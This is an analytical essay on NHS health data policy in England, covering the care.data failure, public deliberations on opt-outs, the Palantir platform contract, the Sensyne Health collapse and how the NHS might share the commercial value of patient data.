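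A blockchain would help if patients suspected the NHS of rewriting its own logs, but the most common concern in Understanding Patient Data's 2026 poll, picked by 44 per cent, was that the wrong people would see their data. An ordinary log can show that, and a blockchain can't show whether someone had a good reason to look. Audit trails in general have much more support. Members of the public who spent three days discussing a single patient record for NHS England's *National engagement on data* (2025) thought an audit trail was essential, and people from marginalised groups were especially keen.

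### Why care.data failed

Timmis blamed the collapse of care.data on poor explanation, which left people worried about consent and security. (She also wrote that the scheme had used personal data, although NHS England had not yet collected any from GPs.) Plenty of evidence shows that the communication was bad. NHS England sent leaflets to 26.5 million households, according to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*. Carter and colleagues describe a leaflet that could have passed for junk mail. It mentioned care.data only in a web address, explained the benefits but not the risks, and came without an opt-out form.

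Carter and colleagues nevertheless argued that the trouble went deeper, because care.data had legal authority but lacked a "social licence". They took the term partly from the mining industry, where protests can stop a company working even if it obeys every law. In their view, people seldom study the rules of research before taking part, and instead look for signs that the people running it are trustworthy and that it serves the public. Patients were used to GPs keeping their secrets, but GPs were now contractually obliged to hand over records each month unless the patient objected. One of the scheme's six official aims was to "drive economic growth", so patients could reasonably wonder whom it was meant to benefit.

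Ainsworth and Peek (2020), in *Citizen's data, healthcare and trust*, reduce the social licence to three conditions: the use of data must serve the public good, give people something in return and not exploit them. This account explains more than Reform's, because a clearer leaflet would have told patients about the economic aim and the GPs' obligation, and some would have objected more strongly.

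The licence argument also has weaknesses. Carter and colleagues wrote after the scheme had stalled, and because nobody can measure a licence beforehand, it is easy to say afterwards that a failed project lacked one. A better test came in 2021, when NHS Digital planned another large collection of GP records, GP Data for Planning and Research. More than 1.3 million people opted out in one month, and the collection never started. The NHS already had a national opt-out and years of advice on communication, but these did not prevent the reaction. However, critics said the 2021 scheme gave patients too little notice, so poor communication may explain part of the reaction.

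### Asking the public at length

Since 2024 NHS England and the health department have paid for something more ambitious than a leaflet. NHS England's *National public engagement on the use of health and care data* (2023) set aside up to £2 million, mostly for large public deliberations. The research agency Thinks Insight & Strategy has now run four:

| Dates | Subject | Core group | Marginalised or seldom-heard people | Survey |
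|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2024 | Who should have access to data | 120 | 88 | 4,000 |
| November 2024 – January 2025 | Single Patient Record; secondary use of GP data | 120, of whom 98 finished | 76 | 2,000 |
| February–April 2025 | Opt-outs | 123, of whom 106 finished | 72 | 2,006 |
| November 2025 – January 2026 | Linking health data with other data | 133, of whom 115 finished | 71 | 2,068 |

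The core groups spent 15 to 18 hours hearing from specialists and debating case studies. For the first round, NHS England recruited 90 of the 120 people by writing to households and choosing at random from those who replied. It selected the other 30 to fill gaps, including people wary of sharing data. The survey then tested the conclusions on people who had not taken part in the discussions.

In the second round, the core group overwhelmingly wanted a regional or national body, rather than individual practices, to decide on secondary uses of GP data. This conflicts with medConfidential's defence of GPs' control. But participants also wanted some independence from politicians, so they did not endorse giving the decision to ministers. Survey respondents, who had about ten minutes to think, were more reluctant to take control away from GPs. Most patients will have thought about any change about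 as little as those respondents had.

The third round covered opt-outs. The core group recommended that patients should no longer be able to opt out of having their data used for planning, which 77 per cent of the group found acceptable, but should keep the right to refuse its use in research. About a quarter saw a strong case for allowing no opt-out at all, on the grounds that people who use a free health service owe it their data. But many transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse feared that someone could use even de-identified data against them, and some wanted to keep the opt-out for planning too. NHS England also reports wide support for one simple place to make the choice, with occasional reminders.

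The health department has these recommendations and is reviewing the opt-out. It had not announced a new system by July 2026. Its hardest task may be defining "planning". If a hospital and a company analyse which patients miss appointments and publish the findings, they are doing both planning and research. Population health, which was the subject of Reform's roundtable with Tim Ferris, then NHS England's director of transformation, is also hard to classify. Analysts search a whole area's records for people at high risk, which is planning, and then a nurse rings one of them, which is direct care.

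The fourth group was stricter, perhaps because it was discussing linking health data to benefits and immigration data, among other kinds. NHS England's *Cohort 4 report* records no agreement on whether officials should ever use health data for enforcement. Participants wanted an independent national body that could overrule government departments, a specific opt-out for data linking, and access only for named people in accredited secure data environments.

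These exercises give much better evidence than polls do of what people think once they understand the subject, but weaker evidence of what the public will tolerate, because the government chose the subjects and few patients will ever spend 18 hours on them.

### Opt-outs, AI and Palantir

Understanding Patient Data reached similar conclusions from more than 100 sources. In its own poll of 1,279 people, 89 per cent were comfortable with the use of their health data, but 49 per cent said that this depended on the situation. Its four conditions for confidence are clear public benefit, trusted organisations, visible oversight and real public influence over decisions. The first is almost the same as a condition of the social licence. Understanding Patient Data also says that stories about risk reach audiences 110 times larger than stories about benefits. That figure compares the total monthly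 visitors of the outlets, many of whom never saw the stories, so it probably reflects the size of outlets such as the *Daily Mail* more than what people read about health data.

Opt-out rates are a poor guide to opinion. A quarter of respondents told Understanding Patient Data that they had opted out of sharing health data in some way, while the official national rate for England was 5.7 per cent in June 2026. There are other ways to opt out, but many people are evidently unsure what they have chosen. medConfidential notes that practices with high rates seem to be the ones that ask new patients to choose, which suggests that the national rate is low partly because many patients are never asked. Opt-outs also distort the data, since women opt out more than men and Londoners more than people elsewhere.

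AI divides people more than the use of data does. *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (Duffy, Clark and MacAskill, 2026) reported in May 2026 that a King's College London survey had found 37 per cent of the public in favour of AI in clinical decisions and 38 per cent against, with strong opponents outnumbering strong supporters by almost two to one. The most common feeling was anxiety about safety and accuracy. Yet 15 per cent had asked a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. A patient could be happy for researchers to use their records and still not want an algorithm to choose their treatment, so public consent to data use would not amount to support for AI in clinical decisions.

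The fiercest current dispute is about Palantir, an American company that supplies the software for the Federated Data Platform under a £330 million contract and also does defence and surveillance work. The platform links data held by different NHS organisations, for jobs such as managing waiting lists and planning discharges. Only 35 per cent of people in Understanding Patient Data's poll supported the partnership. In a YouGov survey of 2,097 adults for the campaign group Ekō in July 2026, 76 per cent found it unacceptable for American technology firms to handle patient data for the NHS.

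The health minister James Frith told MPs that mistrust of Palantir was driving people to opt out, with roughly 60,000 more doing so in four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*). That is far fewer than the 1.3 million who opted out in June 2021, or the 3.46 million who had already opted out. The opt-outs may also have little effect on Palantir. NHS England says the national opt-out does not apply to the platform's current use because it supports direct care. People who opt out in protest therefore withhold their data from researchers while it stays on the platform.

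Data on volunteers in UK Biobank, a large medical research project, was offered for sale in China in 2026, but this caused no comparable rise in opt-outs. This fits the idea that people care about who benefits from their data as well as about security. The comparison is loose because Biobank's participants had signed up for research and most patients have no data in it.

By June, after MPs had called reliance on Palantir a weakness, the government was reviewing the company's contract, which it could have ended in 2027 under a break clause. On 16 November 2026 it announced that the contract would instead run until March 2029. Ministers will start looking for a replacement in late 2027, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). Good Law Project celebrated the announcement as a victory in *WIN* (2026), but the campaign group Foxglove objected in *Government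 announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) that ministers could have ended the contract sooner and were keeping Palantir for two more years.

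## Fair terms for companies that use NHS data

The NHS pays Palantir for software, but other companies want data from the NHS. They use patient records to develop drugs or AI tools, which they then sell, sometimes back to the NHS. In *Making NHS data work for everyone*, Harwich and Rose Lasko-Skinner asked what the NHS should get in return.

### The value exchange

They called this bargain the "value exchange". The company brings technical skill, and the NHS brings the data and the doctors who can explain them, for instance by saying why a hospital repeated a scan. Patients contribute the histories in the records but are not parties to the contract. In return, the company gets a product to sell, the NHS may get money or a cheaper product, and patients should get better care. Harwich said in *A national strategy to harness the value of healthcare data* that patients should be the main beneficiaries.

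Hospitals had no national guidance on what counted as a fair exchange or which kinds of partnership to consider, so each made its own arrangements. Reform called the result "a messy patchwork", according to DataIQ's article on the report, *NHS risks losing revenue without data strategy*. Some hospitals traded data for free use of whatever the company built. Lord Freyberg told the House of Lords in September 2018 that such deals were "giving away the family's digital silver", in a debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2018). Reform also worried that, where deals paid well, a famous hospital with tidy records might earn a good income while its neighbour earned nothing, even if each contract was fair in itself.

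### Fees, royalties and shares

The report included what Reform described as the first table of commercial models that the NHS could explore. Ghafur, Fontana and colleagues (2020), in *NHS data*, a paper from Imperial College London, cited the report as one of two sources for their own table, and Harwich took part in the workshop behind the paper. This is the clearest documented case of the report's influence. The Imperial table covers ten arrangements:

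| Arrangement | What the NHS gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | Nothing directly, though patients may benefit | The company keeps all the income |
| Free or discounted product | Use of the product | It may never work, and other hospitals may still have to pay |
| One-off fee | Certain money, quickly | It may be small, or too high for small companies |
| Milestone payments | A fee at each stage, such as approval or a sales target | Little if the product fails |
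| Royalty | A share of the product's sales | Nothing without sales, and the NHS still pays for the product |
| Profit share | A share of the company's profits | Young companies may make none for years |
| Shared intellectual property | Some control over the invention | Hard to manage, and brings no income by itself |
| Shares | Part ownership of the company | Hard to set a fair stake; little or no income for some time |
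| Golden share | Power to outvote other owners on certain matters | Companies dislike it, and the financial benefit is unclear |
| Spin-out | A state-owned company that holds the data or inventions | No income until a partner or investor joins |

An invented example shows how much the form of payment matters. A start-up worth £20 million wants a hospital's scans to build a diagnostic tool. It offers the hospital a choice of £1 million now, 3 per cent of sales, or 5 per cent of its shares, which are also worth £1 million.

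| Outcome | Fee | Royalty | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool earns £100 million in sales and a buyer pays £200 million for the company | £1 million | £3 million | £5 million |
| The tool fails and the company closes | £1 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| The tool earns £100 million, but lenders take over the indebted company | £1 million | £3 million, if the new owners honour the contract | Almost nothing |

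In the good case, the hospital's shares bring in £5 million rather than £10 million because start-ups usually issue new shares to raise money. Here the company doubles its number of shares, which halves the hospital's stake to 2.5 per cent.

If the tool has a one in four chance of success, and we ignore the case of the lenders, the royalty is worth £750,000 on average and the shares £1.25 million. The shares look like the best offer, but the hospital would have a three in four chance of getting nothing. A national fund with stakes in 40 companies could take that risk much more easily than one hospital with a budget to balance.

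This is a good argument for the "sovereign health fund" promoted by Future Care Capital, a health and social care charity and think tank. *How a radical new health model could ensure NHS data is used* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a scheme in which companies would apply to use datasets and the health service would share in the proceeds. Parry Mitchell, a Labour peer, had pressed for such a fund in *NHS* (2018), a speech to the Lords. He thought it could employ negotiators able to deal with the global technology companies, which had "outnegotiated" individual trusts. Mitchell declared that he owned shares in Sensyne Health, the company whose deals Reform thought were the best local model.

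### What became of Sensyne

Sensyne, founded in Oxford by the former Labour science minister Paul Drayson, used AI to analyse anonymised hospital records and sold its findings to drug companies. Its shares began trading on AIM, London's junior stock market, at 175p in August 2018, four months before Reform's report. By October 2019 it had agreements with five NHS trusts, each of which received £5 million of shares and a royalty on any product developed with its data, according to Digital Health's *Sensyne Health CEO believes data sharing confidence 'will increase'*. Trusts also got annual payments towards their IT. Thirteen trusts had signed up by December 2021, Cambridge University Hospitals says in *Our agreement with Arcturis*.

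DataIQ reported that Reform favoured the model because both the NHS and the company would benefit financially. But Reform was concerned that the model might make some trusts richer than others.

Sensyne's shares became almost worthless. In April 2022 the company said it was unlikely to survive the month without new money, and agreed a £15 million rescue that let its lenders convert their loans into shares. The share price fell by as much as 89 per cent in a day, according to Bloomberg's *U.K. Labour Peer's Data Firm Drops 89% on Shareholder Wipeout* (2022). By 19 April it was 1.24p, Alliance News reported in *Sensyne Health shares plummet as AIM delisting proposed* (2022). The company left the stock market in May. The London Stock Exchange had earlier fined Sensyne £406,000 over undisclosed executive bonuses, according to City A.M.'s *Ex-Labour minister Drayson booted from company he founded*.

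Great Ormond Street, the London children's hospital, had agreed to take 1,428,571 shares when they were worth about £2 million, according to *Sensyne Health was delisted from AIM* (2022), an article reposted on a blog. At 1.24p each, they would have sold for less than £18,000. The hospital had not yet handed over any data. Oxford's university and hospital trust together lost $11.12 million and Chelsea and Westminster lost $6.52 million, according to Fudzilla's *Two NHS hospitals lose millions over AI start-up crash* (2022). Fudzilla wrote that the hospitals had "poured cash" into Sensyne, but it also reported that they had received the shares in exchange for data, so they lost most of their payment rather than money they had invested.

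Reform could not have known in 2018 that Sensyne would fail. But shares in a newly listed company with an unproven business are obviously risky, and Reform's published concern was that trusts would gain too much from them. The rest of the model has held up better. The annual payments did not depend on the share price, and the company still operates, as Arcturis, so any royalty rights the trusts kept could still pay if its research leads to a drug. Sensyne's failure is therefore a stronger argument against payment in shares than against royalties.

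Owning shares in a company also gives a trust a conflict of interest, because the trust then has a financial reason to send the company more data or buy its products, even if a rival's are better.

### What the data might be worth

NHS data has no market price, so a hospital cannot easily tell a good offer from a bad one. The same records can be shared with many companies, and their value depends on how they are used. Ghafur and colleagues advise trusts to consider how much the product relies on the data, what other help the NHS gives and whether the company could get similar data elsewhere. Cleaning and linking the data also affect its value. EY's *How we can place a value on health care data* values an electronic record at typically under £100, or £1,000 to £5,000 when it is combined with genetic and other detailed data about the patient.

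Reform suggested a comparison with IBM's purchase of Merge Healthcare, an American medical-imaging company. Cross reported that IBM paid $1 billion and acquired 5 to 6 million patients' records with the company. If IBM had been buying only the records, it would have paid roughly $170 to $200 for each. At that rate, the NHS's 55 million GP records would be worth about $9 billion to $11 billion. But IBM also bought a business, so the records alone presumably cost less. Reform thought that, if companies could use them with patients' consent, NHS records should be worth considerably more than American ones because they follow a diverse population from birth to death. Since the first adjustment lowers the estimate and the second raises it, the comparison is of little use in a negotiation.

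In its account of Reform's report, DataIQ included an estimate, credited only to "some", that NHS data could be worth around £10 billion a year. The origin of this figure is unknown. The consultancy EY is the obvious candidate because it valued the data at £9.6 billion a year, but Digital Health's *NHS data worth £9.6bn per year, says Ernst & Young* (2019) dates that estimate to July 2019, seven months after the report. EY had been advising Sensyne since November 2018, according to Med-Tech News' *Clinical AI company welcomes healthcare data report*, so it may have been discussing such figures privately, but this is a guess. The connection is also a reason to treat EY's own estimate with some care.

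EY's £9.6 billion also includes savings for the NHS, better health for patients and gains to the wider economy, so it is not an estimate of what companies would pay. If better data prevented a £1,000 hospital admission, the saving would add to EY's total even if no company paid anything. EY gave a much vaguer estimate of the market value, "several billion pounds" for the data as a whole, and did not suggest that the NHS could collect that amount every year.

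### Reform's proposals

Harwich and Lasko-Skinner wanted the health department to study how each commercial model would affect richer and poorer areas, then write a national strategy. They proposed that the Office for National Statistics develop a framework and accounting standard for valuing health data. NHS England and NHS Digital would keep a register of every data-sharing agreement with a private company, and an independent unit of lawyers and business experts would help local bodies negotiate.

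The register was probably the most useful of these and among the cheapest. Negotiators learn from earlier deals what to ask for, and an accounting standard has to be based on real prices. *Healthcare systems must get fair value for their data*, a paper in the BMJ, points out that health bodies often keep their agreements with technology companies private, so outsiders cannot check whether taxpayers got a proportionate return.

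Reform also asked for local public discussions of the commercial models, involving Caldicott Guardians, the senior staff responsible for confidentiality in NHS organisations. This is hard to reconcile with a national strategy. If people in Leeds rejected royalties and people in Bristol preferred them, the department would have to overrule one group or accept a new set of terms that varied by area.

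Reform returned to regional inequality in *Manufacturing The Future* (2020), an essay written with Future Care Capital. AI developers need people to clean and label data, for example by outlining a tumour on a scan. Companies in China and India had set up this work in very poor areas, starting with simple tasks and moving on to medical images. The essay argued that the Treasury should pay for similar work in "left-behind" parts of Britain, with training for people who knew nothing about health care. This would spread the benefits of NHS data through wages, so a town could gain even if its hospital had nothing companies wanted.

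The idea was original but is far weaker now, because AI can do much of the simple labelling that was meant to give new workers a start, and the harder work needs clinical knowledge. The idea would also have meant showing patients' records to many more people. The essay acknowledged this only by listing safeguards for individual rights among four things for the government to consider.

### Public views of commercial use

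In a 2016 survey by Ipsos MORI for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, 25 per cent of people did not want commercial organisations to have their data under any circumstances. Many of the other 75 per cent may accept some commercial uses but not others. Keep Our NHS Public (2024), a campaign group, concedes that people may support sharing data with universities and charities but finds them ambivalent about profit-making companies.

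More than a third of respondents to a poll for the National Data Guardian gave no view on whether it was fair for companies or the NHS to profit from partnerships that use NHS data. Respondents who already knew about these partnerships were more likely to think the profits fair. Learning about the partnerships may have reassured them, or people who trust companies may take more interest in the subject. A later survey cited by Understanding Patient Data found that 61 per cent of the public knew "very little" or "nothing at all" about NHS data practices.

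Reform expected discussion to help, and cited citizens' juries whose members became more positive over three days about sharing data for public health benefits. We can infer little from this about whether they would accept a company profiting from the data. Cross also objected that people who volunteer for local discussions are likely to have strong feelings, which at the time were more likely to be hostile. A hospital that advertised a meeting in its waiting room would have this problem, but organisers can reduce it by inviting households at random and checking the conclusions in a separate survey, as NHS England did from 2024.

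### Does profit change the NHS?

Some critics would object even to a deal that paid well. In *Data-driven research and healthcare* (BMC Medical Ethics, 2023), Kerasidou and Kerasidou asked why people trust the NHS but not its data sharing with companies. Drawing on political theory, they argued that public trust depends on an institution's purpose. Successive governments have asked the NHS to produce wealth as well as health, and the two ethicists regard this as "a major shift in the institutional character of the NHS". If they are right, better contracts won't restore trust, because patients are reacting to the new purpose. They called for the drawbacks to be examined as well as the benefits, and for a public debate about which values the NHS should promote.

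The NHS has always depended on private companies. It buys drugs and scanners from them, and university researchers usually need a company to turn a discovery into a treatment. Ghafur and colleagues note that researchers and companies have been able to pay for access to hospital and GP datasets for decades. They also argue that trust suffers when the NHS is not properly compensated, so refusing payment could reduce trust further.

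This answers a general objection to companies, but not all of the ethicists' argument. A hospital that buys a scanner has no stake in the manufacturer's profits, but a hospital that holds shares in a company or collects royalties from it does. The ethicists' objection is strong against a deal like Sensyne's, but weak against a fee that covers the cost of preparing the data. It also counts against a sovereign health fund, whose purpose would be to make money.

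### From the Centre of Expertise to the Health Data Research Service

The government adopted something close to Reform's negotiating unit, but the dates suggest it was already working on the idea. On 5 December 2018, six days before PharmaTimes covered the report, the government published a Life Sciences Sector Deal with the industry. The deal proposed model agreements for the NHS and a framework for sharing the benefits of patient data, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *President welcomes new Life Sciences Sector Deal*. Ministers also committed to a centre of expertise that month. The UK government's *Creating the right framework to realise the benefits for patients* (2019) set out the centre's role without mentioning Reform. Reform may have influenced officials in conversation, but no document shows that it did.

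The 2019 policy required NHS bodies to agree terms that were fair to the whole health service as well as to themselves, and barred them from giving any one organisation exclusive access to raw data. They also had to be transparent about their agreements, but the policy did not create a register. The centre was to give legal and commercial advice, draft standard contracts and develop ways of valuing partnerships. The government placed it inside NHSX, its unit for NHS technology, so it was not independent. It later became the Centre for Improving Data Collaboration, as NHS England explains in *Why we are here*.

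Citizens' juries later discussed what makes a fair partnership between the NHS and those who use its data (NHSX, 2019). Reform had wanted people to discuss a very similar question, but NHS England and Understanding Patient Data organised the juries nationally instead of leaving them to each area.

In July 2023, NHS England set out more detailed terms in its Value Sharing Framework. It said the health service should always charge for access, at least enough to recover its costs, and should seek a share of any value in proportion to its contribution. The price should depend on how the data is used, so a university and a company doing the same work would pay the same. Reform had suggested that the NHS might need to treat companies based and taxed in the UK differently from those overseas. NHS England's examples of ways to share value include upfront fees, subscriptions, milestone payments and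 royalties. They do not include company shares, which seems wise after what happened with Sensyne.

In 2018 Mitchell complained that "fair" was a "soft, woolly word" and wanted the NHS to maximise the value of its data. NHS England's *A guide to effective NHS data partnerships* still tells trusts to maximise the wider benefit to society, including a fair share of any financial return. This is more sensible than seeking the highest price, because a high fee could stop a small company developing something that patients need. But the guide doesn't give hospitals a figure to use in negotiations.

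Trusts were still complaining about this in 2026. Olajide, Leo and colleagues (2026) represent nine NHS organisations in northern England. In *Commercial principles for data-enabled research and innovation partnerships in the NHS*, they report that in mid-2025 they found no published guidance to help trusts work out the full cost of a commercial request, which might include analysts' time, clinical advice and computing. Trusts therefore risked undercharging and undercutting one another. The group published its own guidance in October 2026, nearly eight years after Reform had described much the same patchwork.

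The newest answer is the Health Data Research Service, which the government announced in April 2025 to give approved researchers easier access to data. A national service could address the regional inequality that worried Reform, because companies would no longer have to approach the hospitals with the best records one by one. In *Health Data Research Service*, Diwakar promised the first services by the end of 2026. On 6 December, in *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026), the service announced £7.2 million for eleven research projects.

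The government has been slower to decide what companies should pay. Its 10 Year Plan for the NHS, as quoted by medConfidential, promised only to "explore ways to derive commercial value" from anonymous health data and to involve the public in developing agreements that return value to the NHS. The service has funding for only five years, as medConfidential points out in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026). A drug can easily take longer than that to reach patients, so any royalties might arrive after the present funding has run out.
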